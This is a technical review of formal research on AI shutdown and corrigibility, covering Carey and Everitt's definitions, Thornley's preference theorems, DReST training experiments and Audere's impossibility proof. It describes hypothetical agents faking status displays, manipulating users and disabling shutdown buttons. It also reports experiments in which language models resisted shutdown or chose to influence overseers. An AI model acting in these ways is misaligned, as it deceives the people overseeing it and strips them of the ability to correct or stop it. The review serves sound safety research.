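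The proposition guarantees the human only 0, which may be much less than she could have had. Suppose that in the ten-step job she sees only the status display, and the agent spends step 1 faking it so that it always looks healthy. Under this policy, the other nine steps are worth 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to her on average and stopping is worth 0, so she has no reason to press the button and is vigilant. The agent would obey a press, and stopping would do no harm. The policy is therefore shutdown instructable, even though it gives her 0.9 and honest work would have given her 6.4.

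If faults had a probability of 0.4, the nine steps would be worth −1.8. She would then have a reason to press the button but would not press it, so the policy would fail. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. The example shows that this holds only if continuing is worse in expectation than shutting down, given what the deceived human still knows. Hudson describes the condition as keeping the human informed enough to request shutdown when that is beneficial, which is stricter than the definition.

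### Shutting down without a request

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. As an alternative, Carey and Everitt define shutdown alignment, which leaves out the request:

if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then P(S = 0 | x) = 1

Such an agent shuts down whenever it needs to, whether or not anyone asks. If it is certain to shut down given x, the two expectations are equal, so the definition means that the agent never leaves the human worse off, given her information, than a shutdown would. An agent that is also cautious therefore benefits her on average.

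Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned because it infers what a user really wants from her reversed request and shuts down whenever it is harming her, yet it is not shutdown instructable.

That trick works only if the chatbot knows exactly how the manipulation distorts her request. If manipulation reverses the request only 80% of the time, the chatbot cannot rule out that it is harming a manipulated user, whatever she says. If it does the opposite of what she asks, it stays with a fifth of the users it harms, so it is not aligned. The only aligned policy after manipulation is to close every time. To be aligned and still have some conversations, the chatbot has to leave the user's judgement alone and close when she asks.

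Theorem 10 makes this general. A shutdown aligned policy must also be weakly shutdown instructable if

- the agent does not shut down in every case,
- its decision determines whether it shuts down,
- it is uncertain about the human's values, so that whenever she requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, shutdown may be the better option,
- it is cautious.

To see why, suppose the agent sometimes ignores a shutdown request. It can act only on what it observes, and its observations don't rule out that the human would be better off if it shut down. It therefore sometimes stays on when it should not, which contradicts alignment. The same argument applies if the agent's policy sometimes leaves the human without vigilance.

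For the theorem to be useful, the uncertainty condition has to be read loosely, with "the better option" meaning the better of shutting down and letting the agent carry on. The definition of vigilance instead compares shutdown with what the agent will actually do. Under that comparison, shutdown is never strictly better with an aligned agent, so such an agent could meet the condition only if nobody ever asked it to shut down.

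The problem of fully updated deference arises when an agent has learned exactly what the human wants. The agent then no longer meets the theorem's uncertainty condition, so it can be aligned without being obedient.

### When the human changes her mind

Manipulate-and-invert is as good for users as respect-and-obey, but it gives them no real control. The lack of control would show if a user's wishes changed while the chatbot's policy stayed the same. Non-obstruction captures this difference. Turner (TurnTrout) introduced it as a reason for wanting corrigible agents, and Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

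Carey and Everitt represent a change of mind by a new utility function for the human and a new rule for her requests. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after every change in the set, the policy is still at least as good for her as shutting down (E[U] ≥ E[U₀]). They consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that she is still vigilant wherever she was before. Otherwise a change that made her stop paying attention would count against the agent.

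Suppose a user comes to care only about being obeyed. She gets 1 if the chatbot does what she asks and −1 if it does not, and she still makes the same requests. Respect-and-obey is now worth 1, and manipulate-and-invert is worth −1. Closing every time would be worth 0, because she asks for that half the time. The manipulative chatbot is therefore obstructive, even though it was shutdown aligned before the change.

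Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that, across all changes that preserve vigilance, the non-obstructive policies are exactly those that are both obedient and vigilant. To prove that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction, they use the fact that both properties still hold after such a change. The change cannot affect obedience, because do(H = 0) replaces whatever rule the human now follows, and it preserves vigilance by assumption. The argument for Proposition 6, without its last step, then shows that the policy is at least as good as shutting down.

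The proof of the other direction constructs a change for each kind of failure. If the agent might ignore a request in some situation, the human now makes a request in that situation and suffers a loss α whenever the agent ignores her. If she sometimes fails to ask when she should, her requests stay the same, but she suffers a loss α whenever the agent stays on in a situation that calls for shutdown. In both cases, a large enough α makes the policy worse than shutting down.

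Because α can be arbitrarily large, Carey and Everitt require obedience and vigilance with certainty, and warn that even occasional lapses would leave cases in which the human has lost control and is harmed. Weaker conditions are enough if the designer can limit the harm. Suppose the human fails to be vigilant with probability ε, the agent ignores a request with probability δ, and staying on when it should have shut down never lowers the human's utility by more than K. By the reasoning behind Proposition 6, a cautious policy then has an expected utility of at least −(ε + δ)K. For the chatbot, where K = 1, a combined lapse rate of 1% limits the users' expected loss to 0.01. With K = 1,000, the limit is 10.

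Non-obstruction does not require caution. The chatbot that holds the business accounts hostage passes the comparison, since losing 1 is better than losing 3.

### Four algorithms in one framework

These definitions make it possible to compare algorithms that earlier work had studied in separate models. Carey and Everitt analyse three existing methods and propose a fourth.

| Algorithm | What it requires | What it then guarantees |
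|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | planning as if no request will come leaves the human vigilant and the agent able to obey; every instruction is possible; shutdown is always harmless | weak instructability |
| Causal indifference | the best policy under its objective ensures vigilance and caution; some policy is obedient | instructability |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | the agent knows the human's values and observations and controls shutdown; she never asks without need | alignment |
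| Constrained optimisation | the designer can evaluate all three conditions; some policy meets them | instructability |

Utility indifference compensates the agent for a shutdown, and causal indifference evaluates it as if someone outside had set the instruction. Both results require a large enough penalty for failing to shut down after a request. In the proofs, the penalty is large enough that even a policy that rarely disobeys does worse than one that always obeys. Rarer disobedience requires a larger penalty.

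Causal indifference needs weaker assumptions than utility indifference because it gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. It requires that at least one first action leave the agent able to obey, whereas utility indifference requires that the agent be able to obey after whatever first action it prefers. Since causal indifference uses the intervention do(H = 0) directly, the agent would also obey shutdown requests that would never otherwise occur.

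Both methods rely on the assumption that an agent with no interest in the human's request will leave her able to make the right one. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which manipulation itself earns the agent a reward. The formulas in their example don't match its description, so this version uses different numbers. Suppose flattery lengthens a chatbot's conversations, which earns it a small bonus. Flattery also persuades half of the users whom the chatbot harms to let it continue. Users who benefit gain 1 and users who are harmed lose 4.

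Neither kind of indifferent chatbot has an incentive to consider how flattery affects requests, but flattery earns both a bonus, so they flatter everyone. They obey every request they get, and the average user receives 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, compared with 0.5 without flattery. Both chatbots are obedient and cautious, but they do not ensure vigilance.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the human's utility while learning what it is. To be shutdown aligned, it has to know her values by its second decision. This can be reconciled with Theorem 10, which requires the agent to be uncertain, if her honest request is the agent's only source of knowledge, because a request for shutdown then always leaves open the possibility that shutdown is right. An agent that can learn her values some other way may be aligned but still disobey a shutdown request.

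It may also be wrong about how she responds. The counterexample for this method uses three options, but two are enough. Suppose users enjoy flattery, which adds 0.1 to the value of any conversation that continues, and the chatbot believes that flattery reverses their requests. If it is right, flattering users and inverting their requests is worth 0.55 to them, slightly more than the 0.5 from respect-and-obey. It chooses this policy if it is more than 95% sure that flattery reverses requests. If flattery in fact leaves requests unchanged, the chatbot ends the conversation with everyone who benefits and continues with everyone it harms, which is worth −0.45, less than shutting down. The users are vigilant in both cases, but in the second, the chatbot does the opposite of what they correctly request.

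For any reward function R, constrained optimisation chooses the policy with the highest expected R among those that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance. A chatbot that earns 1 for every conversation it continues would normally never close. The constraints rule out both this and manipulating users before obeying them. The chatbot therefore respects users and obeys them, which earns it 1/2. If an agent can reliably shut down without harm, always shutting down satisfies all three constraints, so at least one suitable policy exists.

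### An optimiser that needs the human's utility

To tell whether a policy ensures vigilance and caution, the optimiser has to compare the human's utility with and without a shutdown. Carey and Everitt raise the objection that a designer who had the human's true utility function could simply build an agent that maximises it, while corrigibility was meant to protect people when the agent is given the wrong function. *Core Safety Values* similarly argues that work based on causal influence diagrams is hard to deploy because it assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline.

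In a footnote, Carey and Everitt reply that the constraints could still help with non-obstruction. A utility maximiser serves the preferences the human had when the designer wrote down her utility, while an instructable agent also stops if she later changes her mind.

Carey and Everitt mainly reply that the definitions give other methods a precise target. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's utility. To help her stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of her, or designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could remove incentives to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies. Attainable utility preservation and similar penalties could promote caution by favouring small or reversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect that some of these methods will not guarantee vigilance.

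The circularity is partial, because vigilance depends only on whether stopping is better than what the agent will do, and caution depends on a single average. A designer might know that a chatbot should close when it is making a user miserable without knowing which conversation would be best for her. But optimisation requires these judgements for every possible policy, including strange ones nobody has considered.

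Approximations also bring back the original problem. An optimiser constrained by an imperfect test of vigilance will favour policies that earn a high reward and wrongly pass the test, for example by using a misleading status display that the test accepts. The reply therefore supports using the definitions to judge agents, but the algorithm's guarantee does not hold when the constraints are approximate.

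### Other manipulation, intent and the meaning of shutdown

An instructable agent may still manipulate the human about matters other than shutdown, such as her mood, her preferences or her other instructions. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. Because the agent does so much good, she has no reason to shut it down. It could even manipulate her into being vigilant. The definition limits such manipulation only by requiring that the agent's overall effects be at least as good for her as a shutdown.

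The definition also allows an agent to cause shutdown requests, which D3 forbids. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) deliberately drops this prohibition. It requires an agent to shut down on request in specified circumstances, not to try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Shutdown instructability allows an agent that always shuts down, but Thorstad's competence requirement excludes it.

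The definition also ignores intent, so a chatbot that tries to mislead its users and fails may still satisfy it. Soares and colleagues say that an agent must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive, and capturing that requirement would take a formal definition of intent. Shutdown instructability also depends on how people respond. The same chatbot can be instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one, so a test result from one group may not hold for another.

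Finally, someone has to define S = 0, which raises the same difficulties as specifying the shutdown utility U_S. For instance, switching off an agent may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that an agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user, but they leave a formal definition to others.

The meaning of shutdown can also be unclear to the agent. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained that complying meant continuing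 to ask for the next problem. At least some of the apparent disobedience may have been confusion about which action counted as shutting down.

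## Theorems on preferences about being shut down

The failure of one formula for a corrigible agent doesn't rule out others. Three theorems that Thornley published in 2024 narrow the possibilities. They apply to every agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, however its designers built it. Thornley asks the agent to meet D1, D2, D3 and D5, omitting only D4, the demand about successors.

The agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down.

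### Acting on a preference about the button

Suppose the agent has three options that differ only in how likely they make a press. It can work against the press, leave the button alone, or work towards the press. What it expects to follow a press is the same under all three options, and so is what it expects if no press comes. By Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers what follows without a press will reliably choose to prevent it, and an agent that prefers what follows a press will reliably cause it. The theorem has six conditions:

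- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the lottery it likes better.
- It does not mind shifts of probability between lotteries to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting what it will do at the next step.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

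Each option is a mixture of the same two lotteries, so the agent picks the option that gives the highest probability to the lottery it prefers. If disabling the button in the ten-step job took no time, the agent would disable it, because doing so would give it nine more steps of reward instead of none.

This result is unsurprising, but it gives designers a checklist. An agent that does not try to influence whether the button is pressed must either have no preference about the press or violate one of the conditions.

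### How rarely an agent has no preference

The Second Theorem shows that a lack of preference is easily lost. It again assumes transitivity and the condition about other available options, and adds completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short trajectory X and a long trajectory Y. By completeness it is indifferent, so X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. Let X⁺ be a slightly better version of X. If the agent did not prefer X⁺ to Y, completeness would give Y ≽ X⁺. By transitivity, X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X⁺ would then give X ≽ X⁺, which is false because X⁺ is better than X. The agent therefore prefers X⁺ to Y. By the same argument, any improvement to Y makes the agent prefer Y.

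In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one. Between trajectories of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. If it could discover up to 99 facts, it would have a preference in at least 9,900 of 10,000 pairs. For the same reason, a fixed payoff for shutting down was safe only at exactly 10 when manipulation carried no penalty.

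### Paying early to influence a later press

The Third Theorem shows why a designer cannot count on the time and resources usually needed to tamper with a button to deter a patient agent.

Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a trajectory that yields utility i at one step and j at a later one, and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ for one in which a press comes before the later step. A patient agent gives up a small amount e now for a large enough gain later. For some multiples k and l, it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. Given the conditions of the Second Theorem, at least one of these statements is then true:

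- The agent prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it will give up e to avoid a shutdown.
- The agent prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up e to bring one about.

The proof uses completeness once, to establish that the agent finds ⟨i, j⟩ at least as good as ⟨i, shutdown⟩, or the reverse. In either case, it then applies transitivity to that preference and one of the patient trades.

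Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. If it finds 50 facts at step 1, it does not mind whether it then shuts down or runs for another step and finds nothing. It therefore prefers finding 0 and then 101 facts to finding 50 and shutting down, so it will sacrifice the 50 facts to stay on. A more patient agent would sacrifice more facts at step 1 to stay on.

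Designers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the last condition of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it met in training, and a patient agent may find it worthwhile to look for other kinds. Its dislike might also be too weak to deter it when more is at stake than in training.

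### Indifference and sensible bets

A conflict can also arise without any assumption about completeness or patience. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which Audere posted online in 2023, considers an agent that should pursue a utility function U while being indifferent to some event, such as a press. It proposes two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
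- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The first condition is a version of D5. The second follows from D2 and D3, because an agent that violates it gives up utility in both cases to change the probability of the event.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on either country to win. The courier is a persuasive peacemaker, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. In the table, NS means that he visits Northland with a bet on Southland.

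| Action | Probability that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

NN and NS make a Northland victory equally likely, so the agent prefers NS to NN by sane pure bets. SS is better than NS whoever wins, so the agent prefers SS to NS by weak indifference. It prefers SN to SS by sane pure bets. NN is better than SN whoever wins, so it also prefers NN to SN, which completes a cycle. No agent can meet both conditions without such a cycle. One can build a similar example for any U that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

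This applies to shutdown if we replace a Northland victory with a press of the shutdown button, the visit with behaviour that reassures or alarms the human, and the bet with preparation for stopping or for carrying on. Turner's incoherence argument involved comparing two environments, whereas here the conflict arises within a single choice.

Weak indifference follows from the milder condition that the agent is indifferent between two actions whenever they have the same expected U given a press and the same expected U given no press. Suppose action A has a higher expected U than action B in both cases, and action C has A's expected U in each case but B's probability of a press. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers C to B. By the milder condition, it is indifferent between A and C, so it prefers A to B.

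An agent with the correction term f keeps weak indifference and gives up sane bets, because it bets as if no press will come.

One commenter thinks sane pure bets is the wrong condition to require. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence through careful trials, or more quickly with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. People may be equally unlikely to press the shutdown button under either plan, and sane pure bets then favours the virus. The condition does not depend on *why* a press is unlikely, and models that represent the human only as a probability of pressing have the same weakness.

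### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The Second and Third Theorems assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid their conclusions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

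"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley gives the example of a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent these choices. A POST agent goes further and never prefers a long trajectory to a short one, however much the long one is improved.

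Thornley argues that agents in the real world are never certain when they will shut down. A competent agent gives every trajectory length some probability whatever it does, so it chooses between lotteries that assign different probabilities to the same lengths. Thornley offers this as a reply to the worry that an agent choosing at random between lengths would resist shutdown half the time.

The next step is to show that the agent does not care about these proportions. This starts with extending POST from trajectories to lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, the agent has no preference between them, assuming that it never prefers one lottery to another without preferring some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. If they share some lengths but not all, a preference between them would lead to a cycle. The table shows six plans whose results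 depend on which of three equally likely states is the true one. "Short 3" is a short trajectory that earns 3.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short 3 | short 3 | short 3 |
| B | short 2 | short 2 | long 5 |
| C | short 1 | long 4 | long 4 |
| D | long 3 | long 3 | long 3 |
| E | short 5 | long 2 | long 2 |
| F | short 4 | short 4 | long 1 |

Each plan is better than the next in two states and incomparable to it in the third, and F compares to A in the same way. An agent that preferred A to B for this reason would also prefer B to C, and so on, up to preferring F to A. Larger tables produce the same cycle for an agent that requires an improvement in nearly all states.

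The next assumption is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to change their odds. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose her ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. For a POST agent, this implies a property called Neutrality. The agent chooses one lottery over another if the first is at least as good at every possible length and better at some length, whatever the odds of each length.

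In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A maximiser of expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip at either trajectory length. The neutral agent does so even though its goal is badly wrong. The same holds whenever resisting uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal.

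Neutrality often gives no verdict. Suppose one plan earns 1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better at the short length and the second at the long one. Neutrality+ fills such gaps. The agent prefers X to Y whenever

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ)

where Xₗ is what X yields given length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility for lotteries of that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of the length. Here the investment wins by 3 to 2.

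To add the terms, the agent needs a common scale for different lengths, which Thornley takes from the agent's own choices. A gain at one length equals a gain at another if the agent is indifferent between the two gains when both lengths are equally likely. The proof considers a case where X has the larger sum but Y is better at some lengths. It starts with a lottery slightly worse than X at every length and shifts small amounts of utility from one length to another. The agent is indifferent to each shift. Because the total is still larger than Y's, the shifts can end in a lottery that is better than Y at every length. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to the starting lottery and the final lottery to Y, so by transitivity it prefers X to Y.

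The designer can train the agent to give gains at some lengths more weight than gains at others. The agent then plans as if each length had a fixed probability that the agent could not change, although its actual beliefs may be accurate. With only two lengths, this is the fixed-weight rule from the discussion of utility indifference, with the same strengths and weaknesses. The table assumes equal weights, some chance of either length under every option, and a value of 0 for a proper shutdown in the construction and coin examples.

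| | Value if shut down early | Value if not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step job, working normally | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Ten-step job, disabling the button | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Construction, with halt routine | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Construction, without halt routine | −1,000 | 10 | −990 |
| Coin, watching | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin, building the arm | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button alone and writes the halt routine, but it still builds the arm that presses the button on tails. Thornley accepts that neutral agents manage the news in this way and expects the effort to deter them. In the coin example, building the arm would have to lower the agent's utility by more than 2.5 at each length. Thornley adds that an agent unable to commit in advance has no reason to resist once it has seen the coin, and that the easiest way to commit is likely to be one that people notice.

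Audere's result also applies to Neutrality+. With equal weights, NN and SS score 1.0 and NS and SN score 0.8, so the agent takes the worse bet each time and loses 0.7 in expectation. Other fixed weights can correct one of the two bets, but not both.

### Training agents to be neutral

Standard training tends to produce agents that always choose the same length, because every MDP has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward function called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", to train agents to vary their choice. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

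λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long one in both of the first two rounds has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again and by 1.11 if it switches. Since it cannot remember its choices, it does best by picking each length at random with equal probability and then collecting as much as possible.

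The usefulness score is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given its chosen length. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two lengths.

In the main gridworld, a round ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and collect a coin worth 3. Ten agents trained with the DReST reward learned about as quickly to press it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and one worth 2 when they didn't. Because a designer may not know m exactly, Thornley and colleagues also left it out and varied the value of one of two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between a tenth of the other's value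 and ten times as much.

These agents only had to handle the gridworld they trained in. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, using two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new gridworlds. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the choice and tested it on 1,000 other versions with larger coin values.

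| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

Agents with the ordinary reward were more useful than the DReST agents on the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

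The language model then faced 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer, which would bring more reward overall but less for a given length. The model trained on the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts where influencing shutdown had a downside. On average, Qwen chose to influence shutdown with probability 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's figure fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before the training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterward, it was the most likely choice on 1% or fewer.

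The models have clearly learned to choose between lengths at random. The theory also predicts that such an agent will never give anything up to influence shutdown, but these models did so 23% to 47% of the time. They seem to choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown too, which a competent POST agent is not supposed to do. These models are small, and more capable ones may better distinguish the two kinds of choice. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of Neutrality+ in environments with chance events to future work.

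### Objections to neutral agents

An agent with incomplete preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose it is due a long trajectory with 5 facts. A trading partner offers to swap this for a short trajectory, and the agent may accept. The partner then offers to swap the short trajectory for a long one with only 4 facts, and the agent may accept again. It would end up worse off without ever choosing an option it dispreferred, so it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead plan ahead and refuse the last swap. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past offers affect a choice, but a designer only needs an agent that can take them into account.

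Even if an agent has no motive to change itself, its designers could accidentally undo its neutrality about how long it runs. If they later trained it on an ordinary reward that favoured longer runs, it would have an incentive to choose longer runs every time. To prevent this, they would have to keep rewarding it for varying the length of its runs throughout training.

Successors are a problem because a neutral agent may build helpers to get more done. Thornley points out that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which is also neutral. A capable helper that isn't neutral would require a new training process, which people could watch for and penalise. This argument is less reassuring if the agent can hire existing AI systems that nobody trained to be neutral. It also doesn't cover the simple second program in the ten-step job, which needs no training.

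Neutral agents can also block a shutdown by accident. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes paperclips builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. More buttons would not help if the factory's fumes killed the people who might press them. Neutrality removes the motive to kill them in order to stay on, but gives the agent no reason to avoid killing them as a side effect.

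Neutrality also doesn't make an agent careful. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time, and working 1% of the time. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This works for mistakes that are tolerable if they happen only once.

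Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. Thornley replies to similar cases that the tax evader would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths. The agent therefore makes no mistake by its own standards, but its user still loses $97 on average. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax and notes that it has no upper limit, since a longer run could be worth any amount.

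The agent would be useless if it took as little care to avoid being run over as it takes to avoid being shut down. Thornley prevents this by defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. Under this definition, being hit by a car doesn't shorten the agent's trajectory, but the agent achieves less, so it has a reason to look before crossing. It also has a reason to protect its power supply from people who would pull the plug instead of sending the signal.

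A neutral agent may even resist the signal if surviving would be evidence that it is powerful. If, in the earlier example, it expects 10 paperclips rather than 2 after resisting and surviving for this reason, resisting scores 0 + 10 under Neutrality+, against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. Its resistance would then have almost no effect on whether it shuts down.

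### Requests in place of a button

Thorstad questions whether these theorems rest on the right demand. Thorstad's version of the demand covers shutdown requests made in stated circumstances and lets an agent encourage its own shutdown. The most concerning circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show it is hard to build an agent that people can stop in time.

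The main target is the First Theorem, which describes what an agent does when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, and a shutdown request can likewise change an agent's choice. It can do so in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so the agent may come to prefer shutting down. The theorem still applies, but it now predicts that the agent will seek shutdown, which Thorstad's version allows. Second, an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it violates the last of the theorem's six conditions.

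The appeal to evidence repeats the argument of the off-switch game and fails in the same cases, such as Carey's agent with a sign error, which preferred the risky action whatever the human recommended. The agent may also act before there is any request to learn from or defy. In the ten-step job, it disables the button on step 1, before the human has noticed a fault, and the Third Theorem shows that a patient agent may accept a loss to interfere this early. Thorstad's version forbids the agent from preventing requests, but an agent will comply only if it already values the information in a request or cares about being stoppable.

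The Second Theorem still holds, because its proof does not involve buttons or requests. Its conclusion matters less, though, because preferring the shorter trajectory no longer counts as a fault.

Audere's result changes more without D3. An agent may then give something up to make a press more likely, so weak indifference needs to apply only when the better action is also at least as likely to lead to a press. If a Northland victory stands for a press, the agent no longer has to prefer NN to SN, and the cycle disappears. The remaining order, from best to worst, is SN, SS, NS, NN, which puts both actions that make a press likely ahead of both that make it unlikely. More generally, for any two press probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and any two expected utilities, there is a pair of actions in which the one more likely to lead to a press is better both with and without a press. The agent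 must prefer that action even if its expected utility is far lower, as with SS and NS. If U has no upper or lower limit, an agent that meets both conditions everywhere therefore always chooses whatever makes a press most likely.

Such an agent would be useless in ordinary work but acceptable when a catastrophe is imminent, which is when Thorstad's demand applies. The restriction to stated circumstances therefore does more to resolve the conflict than the permission to seek shutdown. The restriction also requires the agent to recognise those circumstances. If it cannot do so reliably, it has to behave this way whenever it might be in them.

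Thorstad's objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár on trained agents is more persuasive. The theorem concerns an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training data. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, swapping two values of any reward function that favours shutting down in that situation produces one that doesn't. Because many such swaps are available, the agent is unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad objects that trained models generalize to similar cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. If training included shutdown requests, the agent would not be equally likely to respond to a new request in every possible way.

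## A partially observed, many-step model with five ranked objectives

A designer might avoid the problems of a single goal by giving an agent several ranked goals, with obedience at the top and the task at the bottom. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* develops this idea for agents that face hidden states, act over many rounds and create other agents. Nayebi calls the result "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". *The Oversight Game* cites Nayebi's framework as one that provably meets the criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about preferences.

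The first version, from July 2025, contains the full proofs. The revised version, published by a workshop in February 2026, corrects one definition and no longer describes the framework as "implementable", but it states the same main theorems. Nayebi proves that the agent waits for the human in a single round, but several of the other guarantees fail or hold only under conditions where they guarantee almost nothing.

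### The case against a single reward

Nayebi begins with an impossibility result about finite POMDPs that have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and three special features:

- The action OFF leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0.
- The action REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the largest genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for humans, but the reward function gives them positive rewards.

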